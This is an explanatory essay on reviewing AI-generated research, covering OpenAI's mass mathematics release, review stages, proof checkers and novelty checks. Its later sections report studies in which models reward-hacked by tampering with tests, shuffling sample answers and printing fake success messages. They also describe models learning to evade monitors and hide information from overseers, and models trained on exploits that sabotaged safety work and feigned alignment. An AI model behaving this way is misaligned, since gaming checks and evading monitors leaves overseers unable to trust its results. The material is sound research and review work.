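Chemists recognized known compounds among the A-Lab's 41 materials only after the announcement. To hear such objections beforehand, a team has to organize expert review, but experts have little time. OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 covered 372 mathematical problems in 722 manuscripts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. If a specialist needed 40 hours to read each manuscript, reading all of them would take 28,880 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work.

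### The order of review

A team can save much of that time by starting with the cheapest checks and passing on only the results that survive them.

| Stage | Reviewer | Material | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Software | Code, data or formal proof | Whether the result can be reproduced and breaks no known limit |
| Reading the claim | A specialist in the problem | The claim and its definitions, without the argument | Whether it answers the question people asked, and whether it is already known |
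| Full reading | A specialist in the method | The whole argument, the results it relies on and the record of how it was made | Whether each step holds |
| Reconstruction | Someone who did not do the full reading | The claim and the main idea | Whether the idea works without the original's details |

Suppose reading a claim takes an hour. Doing this for all 722 manuscripts would take 722 hours. The team would save more time than that by ruling out 19 manuscripts that would otherwise have needed 40 hours each.

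Proof checkers have made this stage more important. The website Left to Solve invites people to use AI agents on any of 45,232 open problems, and software checks the proofs. News coverage in early December 2026 reported 2,616 solved problems. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that thousands of the accepted proofs still need human judgment and that many answered the wrong question.

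A definition can hide the counterexamples it excludes. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a cube-shaped hole sealed inside it has twice as many of each, so the result is 4, and for a picture frame it is 0. Euler had not thought of such solids, and mathematicians took about a century more to settle on a definition that excluded them.

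Software cannot take over this stage completely, as *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains. Before a machine can check that a formal statement *S* means the same as an informal question *Q*, someone has to write a formal version of *Q*, called *S*′. A computer can then compare *S* with *S*′, but someone still has to decide whether *S*′ means the same as *Q*. A language model can offer an opinion, but that is also a judgment, not a proof. It helps if the specialist writes down their own understanding of the open problem before seeing the candidate's version.

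A reviewer doing the full reading also needs to know how the result was produced. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI supplied its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, a reader can't tell whether the model tried the original problem first and then switched to an easier one.

Reconstruction takes the most effort, so it makes sense only for important results. Someone who works out an argument again is less likely to repeat a mistake than someone who follows it line by line. One example is the computer scientist Amir Shpilka's own account of a result on matrix multiplication, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). The method taught in school takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> operations to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices, and OpenAI's result lowers the exponent to 9/4.

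It also matters who chooses the reviewers. DeMillo and Lipton object that some of OpenAI's manuscripts are reportedly being screened by experts who were picked for the task and know what outcome the company expects. They call this a flagrant violation of the norms of peer review. Referees in mathematics usually know who wrote a paper, but the author doesn't normally choose them. A team can ask a journal or another outside group to pick the reviewers. It can also mix in a few papers with planted errors to measure how many the reviewers catch.

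### What happened to OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The Chinese news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (金融界, 2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and an updated citation among the changes. A spokesperson described this as the normal, iterative course of research.

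Since one error led to the withdrawal of three papers, reviewers should start with the papers that the most other papers depend on. The three withdrawals amount to 0.4 percent of the release, but this is a poor estimate of the true error rate, because hardly anyone could have read more than a small part of the release in a day.

In September, OpenAI announced an independent advisory group to guide the review of its mathematical results. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group's members called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Since then, mathematicians seem to have divided the checking mostly by interest. People who had worked on a problem looked at the paper about it, and Lean specialists looked at the formal statements. This approach matches papers with competent readers, but nobody is responsible for the less famous results. In late October, 32 mathematicians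 met at Harvard for two days, and one of their five working groups dealt with how to evaluate and publish research (Proofs and Prompts, *Recommendations from the Harvard CMSA summit on Math and AI*, 2026).

There seems to be no public count of how many of the 372 results experts have confirmed. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, the checking was still incomplete, according to the Xena Project.

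Outsiders have checked some later papers faster. On November 24, OpenAI posted a proof that computing a Fourier transform takes fewer operations than people had thought. A week later, Maier (2026) reported in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that one outsider had rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof, though nobody had done the same for the matrix multiplication paper.

By December 5, the website Go Check Yourself had rebuilt the Lean code behind a theorem in that paper, and two separate checkers had accepted it. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes a step that OpenAI's code had left out. The theorem gives a lower bound for a special kind of network, and the site's Lean proof connects that bound to ordinary Boolean circuits. The audit still lists human peer review as open.

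Big O Speedrun, a public tracker of algorithms, labels results as claimed, verified by people or verified in Lean. Separate labels are better than a single "verified" label because a Lean check and a human reading can miss different things. A team could also record who read which parts, and when.

### Harvey's note on integer multiplication

One manuscript in the October release gives a faster way to multiply large whole numbers. In 2021, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven had published a method that multiplies two *n*-bit numbers in about *n* log *n* steps, which most experts believed was the best possible. OpenAI's method takes about

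*n*(log *n*)<sup>1 − ε</sup> steps, with ε = 2<sup>−182</sup>.

The saving is far too small to notice in practice, but it is large in theory because any positive power of log *n* eventually outgrows the improvements researchers had made over the previous decades.

The new method builds on the 2021 algorithm, which very few people understand in full, so Harvey was unusually well placed to judge it. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (October 20, 2026), he calls the result plausible. He writes that he tried to read the paper and its two companions but soon gave up. He then asked Claude Fable 5.1 to explain the main paper and questioned it for two weeks, after which he understood "only a small fraction". He did not check the proof in any serious detail.

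Harvey's opinion is good evidence that the approach makes sense to someone who knows the subject, but much weaker evidence that every step is right. He got his explanations from an AI model that had already evaluated the proof as correct, so his opinion is not independent of that evaluation. He adds that thousands of AI models have probably read the paper by now and that someone would have reported an error. This is somewhat reassuring, but similar models may miss the same mistake.

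He writes that a formal proof in Lean would greatly increase his confidence, provided an expert had checked the definitions and the main statement. He knew of no such proof at the time.

Most reviewers are less open about what they skipped. If Harvey had written only that the result looked plausible, readers might have assumed that one of the world's few experts had checked the proof. A team can avoid such misunderstandings by asking every reviewer to list which parts they read closely, which they skimmed and any help they had from AI.

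### What is expert review for?

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes accepted through a social process, in which mathematicians read it, criticize it, generalize it and use it. DeMillo and Lipton now apply the argument to OpenAI's release, which they call "industrial pollution". They make three objections to relying on proof checkers:

- The formal statement may not say what people think it says.
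- The checker is itself software, which runs on other software, and people have to trust all of it.
- A proof that nobody can read has no use, because its value lies in the ideas that other people take from it.

The opposing view is that a proof is valid whether or not anybody reads it. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) traces this view to David Hilbert, who defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A machine can check such a list. Nesterov calls mathematicians' boasts of absolute truth "a convenient lie", since he knows of nobody who has submitted an article written strictly in Hilbert's system. Lean proofs come much closer to it, so the definition now describes something people produce.

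DeMillo and Lipton's first objection is sound, and it is why a specialist should read the claim. Their second is weaker. They attribute the false Collatz proof to blind spots that Lean shared with a second checker, but the two programs had different bugs, and developers had already fixed one. They also predict that proof checkers will never pass a truly interesting theorem, but by mid-November 2026, Lean had accepted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups.

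Human review also depends on trust. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) points out that most written proofs leave out steps, and that only a few people may be able to follow the details of a very long one. If they miss an error, it can spread through everything built on the proof. A proof checker does not become less accurate over a long proof, so it is usually more reliable than a referee on the narrow question of whether a proof is valid.

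The third objection, about usefulness, is harder to dismiss. Even Aaronson, who is much more welcoming to OpenAI's results than DeMillo and Lipton are, expects in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that their practical value will come from people who understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere, unless people are content to leave that to AI too. But DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they say an unreadable manuscript has effectively no value. Harvey found the multiplication paper unreadable but still learned some of its ideas by questioning a model. Shpilka's exposition may spare other readers that effort.

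They also propose a test in which an AI company picks one theorem, submits an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and sends someone to explain the proof and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so acceptance wouldn't validate the result. The questions would show whether anyone at the company understands the proof. The test would be a poor way to check whether the theorem is true, since a speaker can fail to defend a correct proof and an audience can't check a hundred pages during a talk.

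In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, writes that he believes claims verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. Lean can fill the skeptic's role by rejecting any step that does not follow. But mathematicians also question a claim to correct their own mental picture of it, and a certificate does not do that for them. Friedman therefore says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

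The distinction is sensible, but by his standard most mathematicians don't know much of what they cite. For example, few of those who use the classification of finite simple groups have read its proof. The authority behind a Lean proof is also unusually easy to test, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check.

### Is the result new?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the answers, and Weil deleted the post.

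GPT-5 did useful work by finding papers that the keeper of the list had missed. The mistake was to treat a problem's open status on a website as proof that nobody had solved it. Left to Solve, with more than 45,000 problems, probably includes many that someone has already solved.

A search for earlier work should go by content, because different fields often have different names for the same thing. A team can restate the result without its field's vocabulary, then look for equivalent versions, special cases and consequences. It can also search for a formula, a molecular structure or a sequence of whole numbers without knowing its name. Language models are good at searching by content, including in other languages, but someone has to open each paper they cite and confirm that it contains the result.

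The team should then ask specialists, including some from neighboring fields, because they may know of unpublished results or ones with misleading titles. Krenn, for example, recognized the older technique behind his program's entangled state only after talking to his supervisor.

The question reviewers are asked affects what they find. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate the novelty of AI-generated research ideas. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24 percent) either paraphrased an earlier paper's method step by step or borrowed heavily from one. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed these cases with the original papers' authors.

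With only 50 documents, the true share could plausibly be from about 14 to 37 percent, and newer systems may do better or worse. But the AI-written documents did not credit their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors were inadequate at catching copied ideas. These detectors mostly look for similar wording, and a language model can easily describe an old method in new words. Organizers should therefore ask reviewers to name the closest existing work and explain how the result differs from it.

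No search can prove that a result is new, so a team can honestly report only that it found no earlier version, along with where it looked, whom it asked and when.

### Reviewers' workload and wrongful rejection

Checking is becoming a bottleneck outside mathematics as well. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own impressions, but they are what one would expect when ideas become easier to generate and experiments don't become easier to run.

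The people who produce results often leave others to check them. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) summarizes a report by The Verge based on the reactions of more than three dozen mathematicians, and describes the work of checking OpenAI's release as falling on everyone else. Before publishing, a producer can do more of this work itself by running the automatic checks, comparing each claim with the original problem and searching the literature. It can also release the most important results first, with a readable explanation of each.

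Overloaded reviewers may start to reject results without really examining them. When most results are sound, this can do more damage than letting errors through. Suppose 95 percent of the 722 manuscripts are sound, and reviewers misjudge one in ten of both the sound and the unsound ones. They would accept about 4 of the 36 unsound manuscripts but reject 69 of the 686 sound ones, so roughly two-thirds of their rejections would be mistakes.

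A quick rejection is safe when the claim has been proved impossible. The American Mathematical Society's screeners turn away papers that claim to trisect an arbitrary angle with ruler and compass, which mathematicians proved impossible in the nineteenth century. They also turn away elementary proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, although no theorem rules out such a proof. That policy rests only on a long record of failed attempts, almost all by human amateurs, which is a poor guide to what a strong AI system will produce.

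Harvey had more reason than most to doubt the multiplication result, because it contradicted what nearly everyone in his field expected. He took it seriously anyway because OpenAI had produced serious results before. Go players also doubted Move 37 at first, thinking it was a mistake.

A result's origin is also a bad reason to reject it. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, objecting in part that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson compares this to G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked him for his strange new identities. The association's complaint about the burden on reviewers was reasonable, but that burden doesn't affect whether the theorems are true.

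Reviewers can reduce wrongful rejections by naming a specific fault, such as a step that does not follow, a counterexample or an earlier paper with the same result. A reviewer who finds a paper too hard to read and gives up should report only that, so that someone else can try.

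## Acting on the verdict

Reviewers judge one candidate at a time, but their verdict is often relevant to other candidates. In a program search, later programs may already have copied an exploit, and in reinforcement learning, training may already have made the exploit more likely. A discovery may contain an idea that solves other problems.

### Removing an exploit from a program search

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a program-search system. After Vesper scores each candidate program, a second AI agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper never builds new programs from a flagged candidate.

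The researchers tested Vesper on fitting 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1, with the sum of the radii as the score. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Yet in searches run without inspection, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex wrote programs that scored more than 10 billion. The researchers ignored scores above 3 when reporting the best results of those searches.

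| Model | Could agents read records of past attempts? | Best score with inspection | Best score without inspection | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 0% |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but its best scores were no higher with inspection than without. Inspection also used part of each search's budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. With only two runs per setting, the small differences may be luck. Exploits did not ruin the searches that allowed them as parents, and a check against the 2.88 limit would have rejected the absurd scores with almost no computation. Inspection is more useful against exploits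 with believable scores.

A team often recognizes an exploit only after it has spread. Vesper runs several populations side by side, and after every 50 programs it copies the top tenth of each population to a neighboring one. OpenEvolve, an open-source system used for comparison, includes the three highest-scoring programs in its prompts. An exploit can therefore influence programs that do not descend from it. To trace this influence, a team needs to record each candidate's parents and the programs in its prompt.

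Some descendants of an exploiting candidate will have lost the exploit and kept useful code. A team can remove all the descendants from the parent pool, repair the evaluator, and readmit those that still score well and pass a new inspection. It should keep flagged candidates in storage, because an inspector can be wrong and a discovery may turn up only once.

The team should then use the repaired evaluator to rescore every earlier winner, including those from before the exploit appeared. The same weakness may have helped them, and scores from two versions of an evaluator are not comparable. If a published result fails, the team should issue a correction.

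Publishing the exploit helps other teams look for it. Dharna and colleagues have set up a public repository of such cases and invite researchers to add to it. A useful report would describe the specification, the exploit, how the team noticed it and what fixed it. It should also give the number of candidates checked, a figure that collections of anecdotes usually lack.

### Penalizing exploits during training

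Deleting an exploit from a database does not undo its effect on a model that has already trained on it. The team has to stop the exploit from earning reward and may have to go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model trained to write machine-learning programs. In early experiments on difficult tasks, rewards stalled at a very low level, and the developers found that models were cheating. One model randomly shuffled the sample answers supplied with a task and submitted them. The developers then had OpenAI's o3-mini inspect each program before it ran. Flagged programs are not run and receive a reward of −0.5, while completed programs receive a reward between 0 and 1 based on their scores.

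This saves computing time, but a legitimate program that o3-mini flags never gets a score that might reveal the mistake. A team could run a random sample of flagged programs in isolation to estimate how often o3-mini flags legitimate ones.

A penalty can also teach a model to avoid detection. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a study from November 2026, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in three environments with deliberate loopholes:

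| Environment | Intended behavior | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve programming problems | Redefine the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | Give the answer a physician would give | Agree with a patient's wrong suggestion, for half the reward |
| Biography | Write an accurate, detailed paragraph | Invent details, because detail counts double |

The monitor was either a probe or an AI judge, normally set to a 5 percent false-alarm rate on validation data. The researchers compared a fixed penalty for flagged answers, a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, and screening, which drops flagged answers from training. They also varied the size of the penalty, the threshold, the judge and the difficulty of the problems, and ran each setup ten times.

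In the coding environment, most runs with a fixed penalty still ended in reward hacking. The rewards partly explain why. Code that compiled earned 0.5, passing the tests earned another 3, and a flag cost 3. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of exploits and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest attempts. An exploit then earns an average of

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8,

while an honest attempt that succeeds 35 percent of the time earns

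0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest attempts earn a higher reward. But on examples from the coding environment, the actual probe caught only 51 percent of exploits and flagged 9.6 percent of honest programs. By the same calculation, an exploit earned a reward of about 1.97 and an honest attempt about 1.26, so cheating earned more even before the model learned to evade the probe.

The model then learned to evade both monitors. Under the AI judge, the share of exploits followed by a block of explanation rose from 5 to 29 percent, and some programs printed "All tests passed!" Under the probe, the model first used exploits that the probe already missed, and later its internal activity shifted so that the probe gave lower scores. Simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time, and whose random errors gave the model no pattern to learn, did at least as well as real monitors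 of similar or higher accuracy.

Screening prevented the shift in internal activity, but the model could still use exploits that the probe missed. Screening brought no benefit with the judge. More capable judges were harder to fool. On easier problems, where honest attempts succeed more often, 60 percent of unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking, compared with 100 percent on hard problems. Very strong proportional penalties led the model to give almost only wrong answers in 40 percent of runs.

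In the other two environments, the researchers combined lower thresholds and easier problems with either a better judge or a screening probe. In medical chat, both combinations brought the exploit down to its rate in training without the loophole. In the biography task, the judge fully suppressed the exploit, but the probe reduced it by only about 9 percentage points.

The best medical probe caught 75 percent of exploits but also flagged 48 percent of legitimate answers. That error rate can be acceptable in training, where the model writes 16 answers to each prompt and keeps producing good ones. But if a search makes a genuine discovery only once, the same filter would have about an even chance of discarding it.

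### What a model learns from rewarded exploits

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models trained in exploitable coding environments went on to misbehave in other settings. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to share their developers' aims. Telling the models during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, largely prevented the wider misbehavior, although the models still cheated.

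Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about two exploits, one of which was ending the program before any test ran. They then placed the model in unrelated scenarios. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and would gain influence if it framed a human colleague for breaking the law.

Runs that learned the exploits became clearly more misaligned on average across these evaluations. Runs in a patched version of the environment did not, which is good evidence that the exploits, rather than training in general, caused the change. Inoculated models cheated but scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. The evidence for inoculation is mixed, since another outside replication found no measurable benefit on the models it tested.

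They also tried to protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model's responses then favored reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned the exploits, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. A model's responses about exploits are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from them, and patching the environment is safer than training the model to describe reward hacking favorably.

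Exploits in saved data can cause trouble later. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, but can also edit the file that checks its answer. They collected 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the check. About 1.2 percent of these, or fewer than 200, passed by cheating.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly by reinforcement learning. After initial training on the saved solutions, several of the others began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eventually cheated in 96 percent of test cases, always by tampering with the check. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated, so the effect depends on the model. Keeping only the solutions that passed the check had not removed the exploits, because they passed too. After repairing the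 check, a team should therefore rescore its saved training examples as well as its winners.

### Penalties for unfamiliar behavior

A team can also try to prevent exploits it has not yet seen by penalizing a policy for departing from a trusted reference policy. The difficulty is that discoveries depart from familiar behavior too. If a reference policy chooses an action with probability *p* and a new policy always chooses it, two common measures of the difference are

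Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence = ln(1/*p*)

chi-squared divergence = 1/*p* − 1.

DeepMind estimated the probability of Move 37 at 1 in 10,000, which gives penalties of about 9.2 and 9,999 under the two formulas. A worthless exploit with the same probability would receive the same penalties, because both formulas measure how unusual an action is, not how good it is.

Laidlaw and colleagues show how much penalty a given proxy needs. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the situations and actions that the two policies produce. Measuring gains over the reference policy in standard deviations, they prove that

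true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)).

If *r* is 0.8 and χ² is 1, any proxy gain above 0.6 guarantees a true improvement. If χ² is 9,999, the proxy gain has to exceed 60. When the proxy matches the true reward perfectly, *r* is 1 and the penalty disappears, so there is no need to penalize Move 37 in a search that scores Go programs only by wins. The penalty should be strong only where the score may not track the true reward. But the bound does not cover anything the reference policy never does, because the χ² divergence is then infinite.

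Developers of language models usually penalize a policy for choosing unfamiliar actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize it for reaching situations and taking actions that are rare under the reference policy. The difference matters when small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step acted much like the reference policy, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

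They tested both kinds of penalty in several simulations, three of which appear below. The figures are true rewards using the chi-squared measure, and higher is better.

| Simulation | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
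| Blood sugar | −72,600 | −599,000 | −74,800 | −47,600 | −43,400 |

The penalty on situations prevented reward hacking in all three simulations. It achieved about 85 percent of the improvement available from training on the true reward in the traffic and blood sugar simulations, but only 16 percent in the pandemic simulation. These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which would be harder to identify without access to that reward.

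The method may penalize a discovery especially heavily if it leads to unfamiliar situations. A penalty on actions applies to a surprising Go move once, but a penalty on situations also applies to the positions that follow, which ordinary games rarely reach.

### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a different approach to exploits that need several steps. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), leaves out later rewards and trains each action only on

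immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The overseer, a person or a model, estimates how useful the step will be without seeing what it leads to. A step that sets up a later exploit gets no reward when the exploit succeeds, so training reinforces the plan only if the overseer approves of the step.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their correctness but not their coverage. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests, even though both methods used the same reward information.

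The approval has to be independent of the outcome. In another test, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its summary. Ordinary training taught it to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and MONA prevented this. But when the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signal returned.

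Using MONA means giving up strategies that work for reasons the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues write that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with it. The method also does not stop single-step exploits, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommend improving monitoring first.

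Good overseers may also be hard to build. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a small simulated world where an agent can block a camera and collect its reward twice. After ordinary training, the agent used this exploit in 91.5 percent of episodes. With a perfect overseer, it did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. With the best overseer trained on examples, Heath saw no exploits, but the agent succeeded only 11.9 percent of the time. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the gap may mostly reflect too little training.

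Whether to restrict a search depends on when a mistake would do harm. Researchers can check a cap set before using it, so restricting that search would sacrifice discoveries for little safety. A fusion reactor's controller acts on the machine immediately, so limits on its behavior are worth some lost performance. A team can also explore freely in a simulator and apply the limits only on the real machine.

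### Building on a discovery

The first version of a discovery often contains parts that do nothing. To find them, a team can delete one part at a time, rescore the result and leave out any part that makes no difference. Those parts should stay out while the team tests the rest, because two parts that do the same job may each seem unnecessary while the other is still there. The team should also test parts that look useless before discarding them, because they may matter, as the seemingly unconnected cells in Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit did.

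Such tests can show that a successful combination includes a harmful part. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that in the biography task, the easier problems and the screening made the improved probe do slightly worse, though both had helped elsewhere. In Vesper, letting agents read records of earlier attempts did not clearly help.

Once a team knows which parts matter, it can try the idea on related problems. An idea that also works on those problems is less likely to depend on a quirk of one evaluator, and it may be more valuable than the original result.

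Romera-Paredes and colleagues generalized in this way from FunSearch's work on cap sets. They also used FunSearch to build admissible sets, collections of vectors that mathematicians can combine into cap sets in very high dimensions. In the code for one successful set, whose vectors had 12 coordinates, they noticed a symmetry. The coordinates fell into four groups of three, and rotating the three coordinates within any group left the set unchanged.

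The researchers then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry. With four groups of three, including one vector can bring in up to 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 at once, which leaves far fewer choices and lets the search handle larger problems. The search found larger admissible sets, which helped raise the proven minimum growth rate of the largest cap sets from about 2.2180<sup>*n*</sup> to 2.2202<sup>*n*</sup> in *n* dimensions. People, not FunSearch, came up with the restriction, by reading a program short enough to understand.
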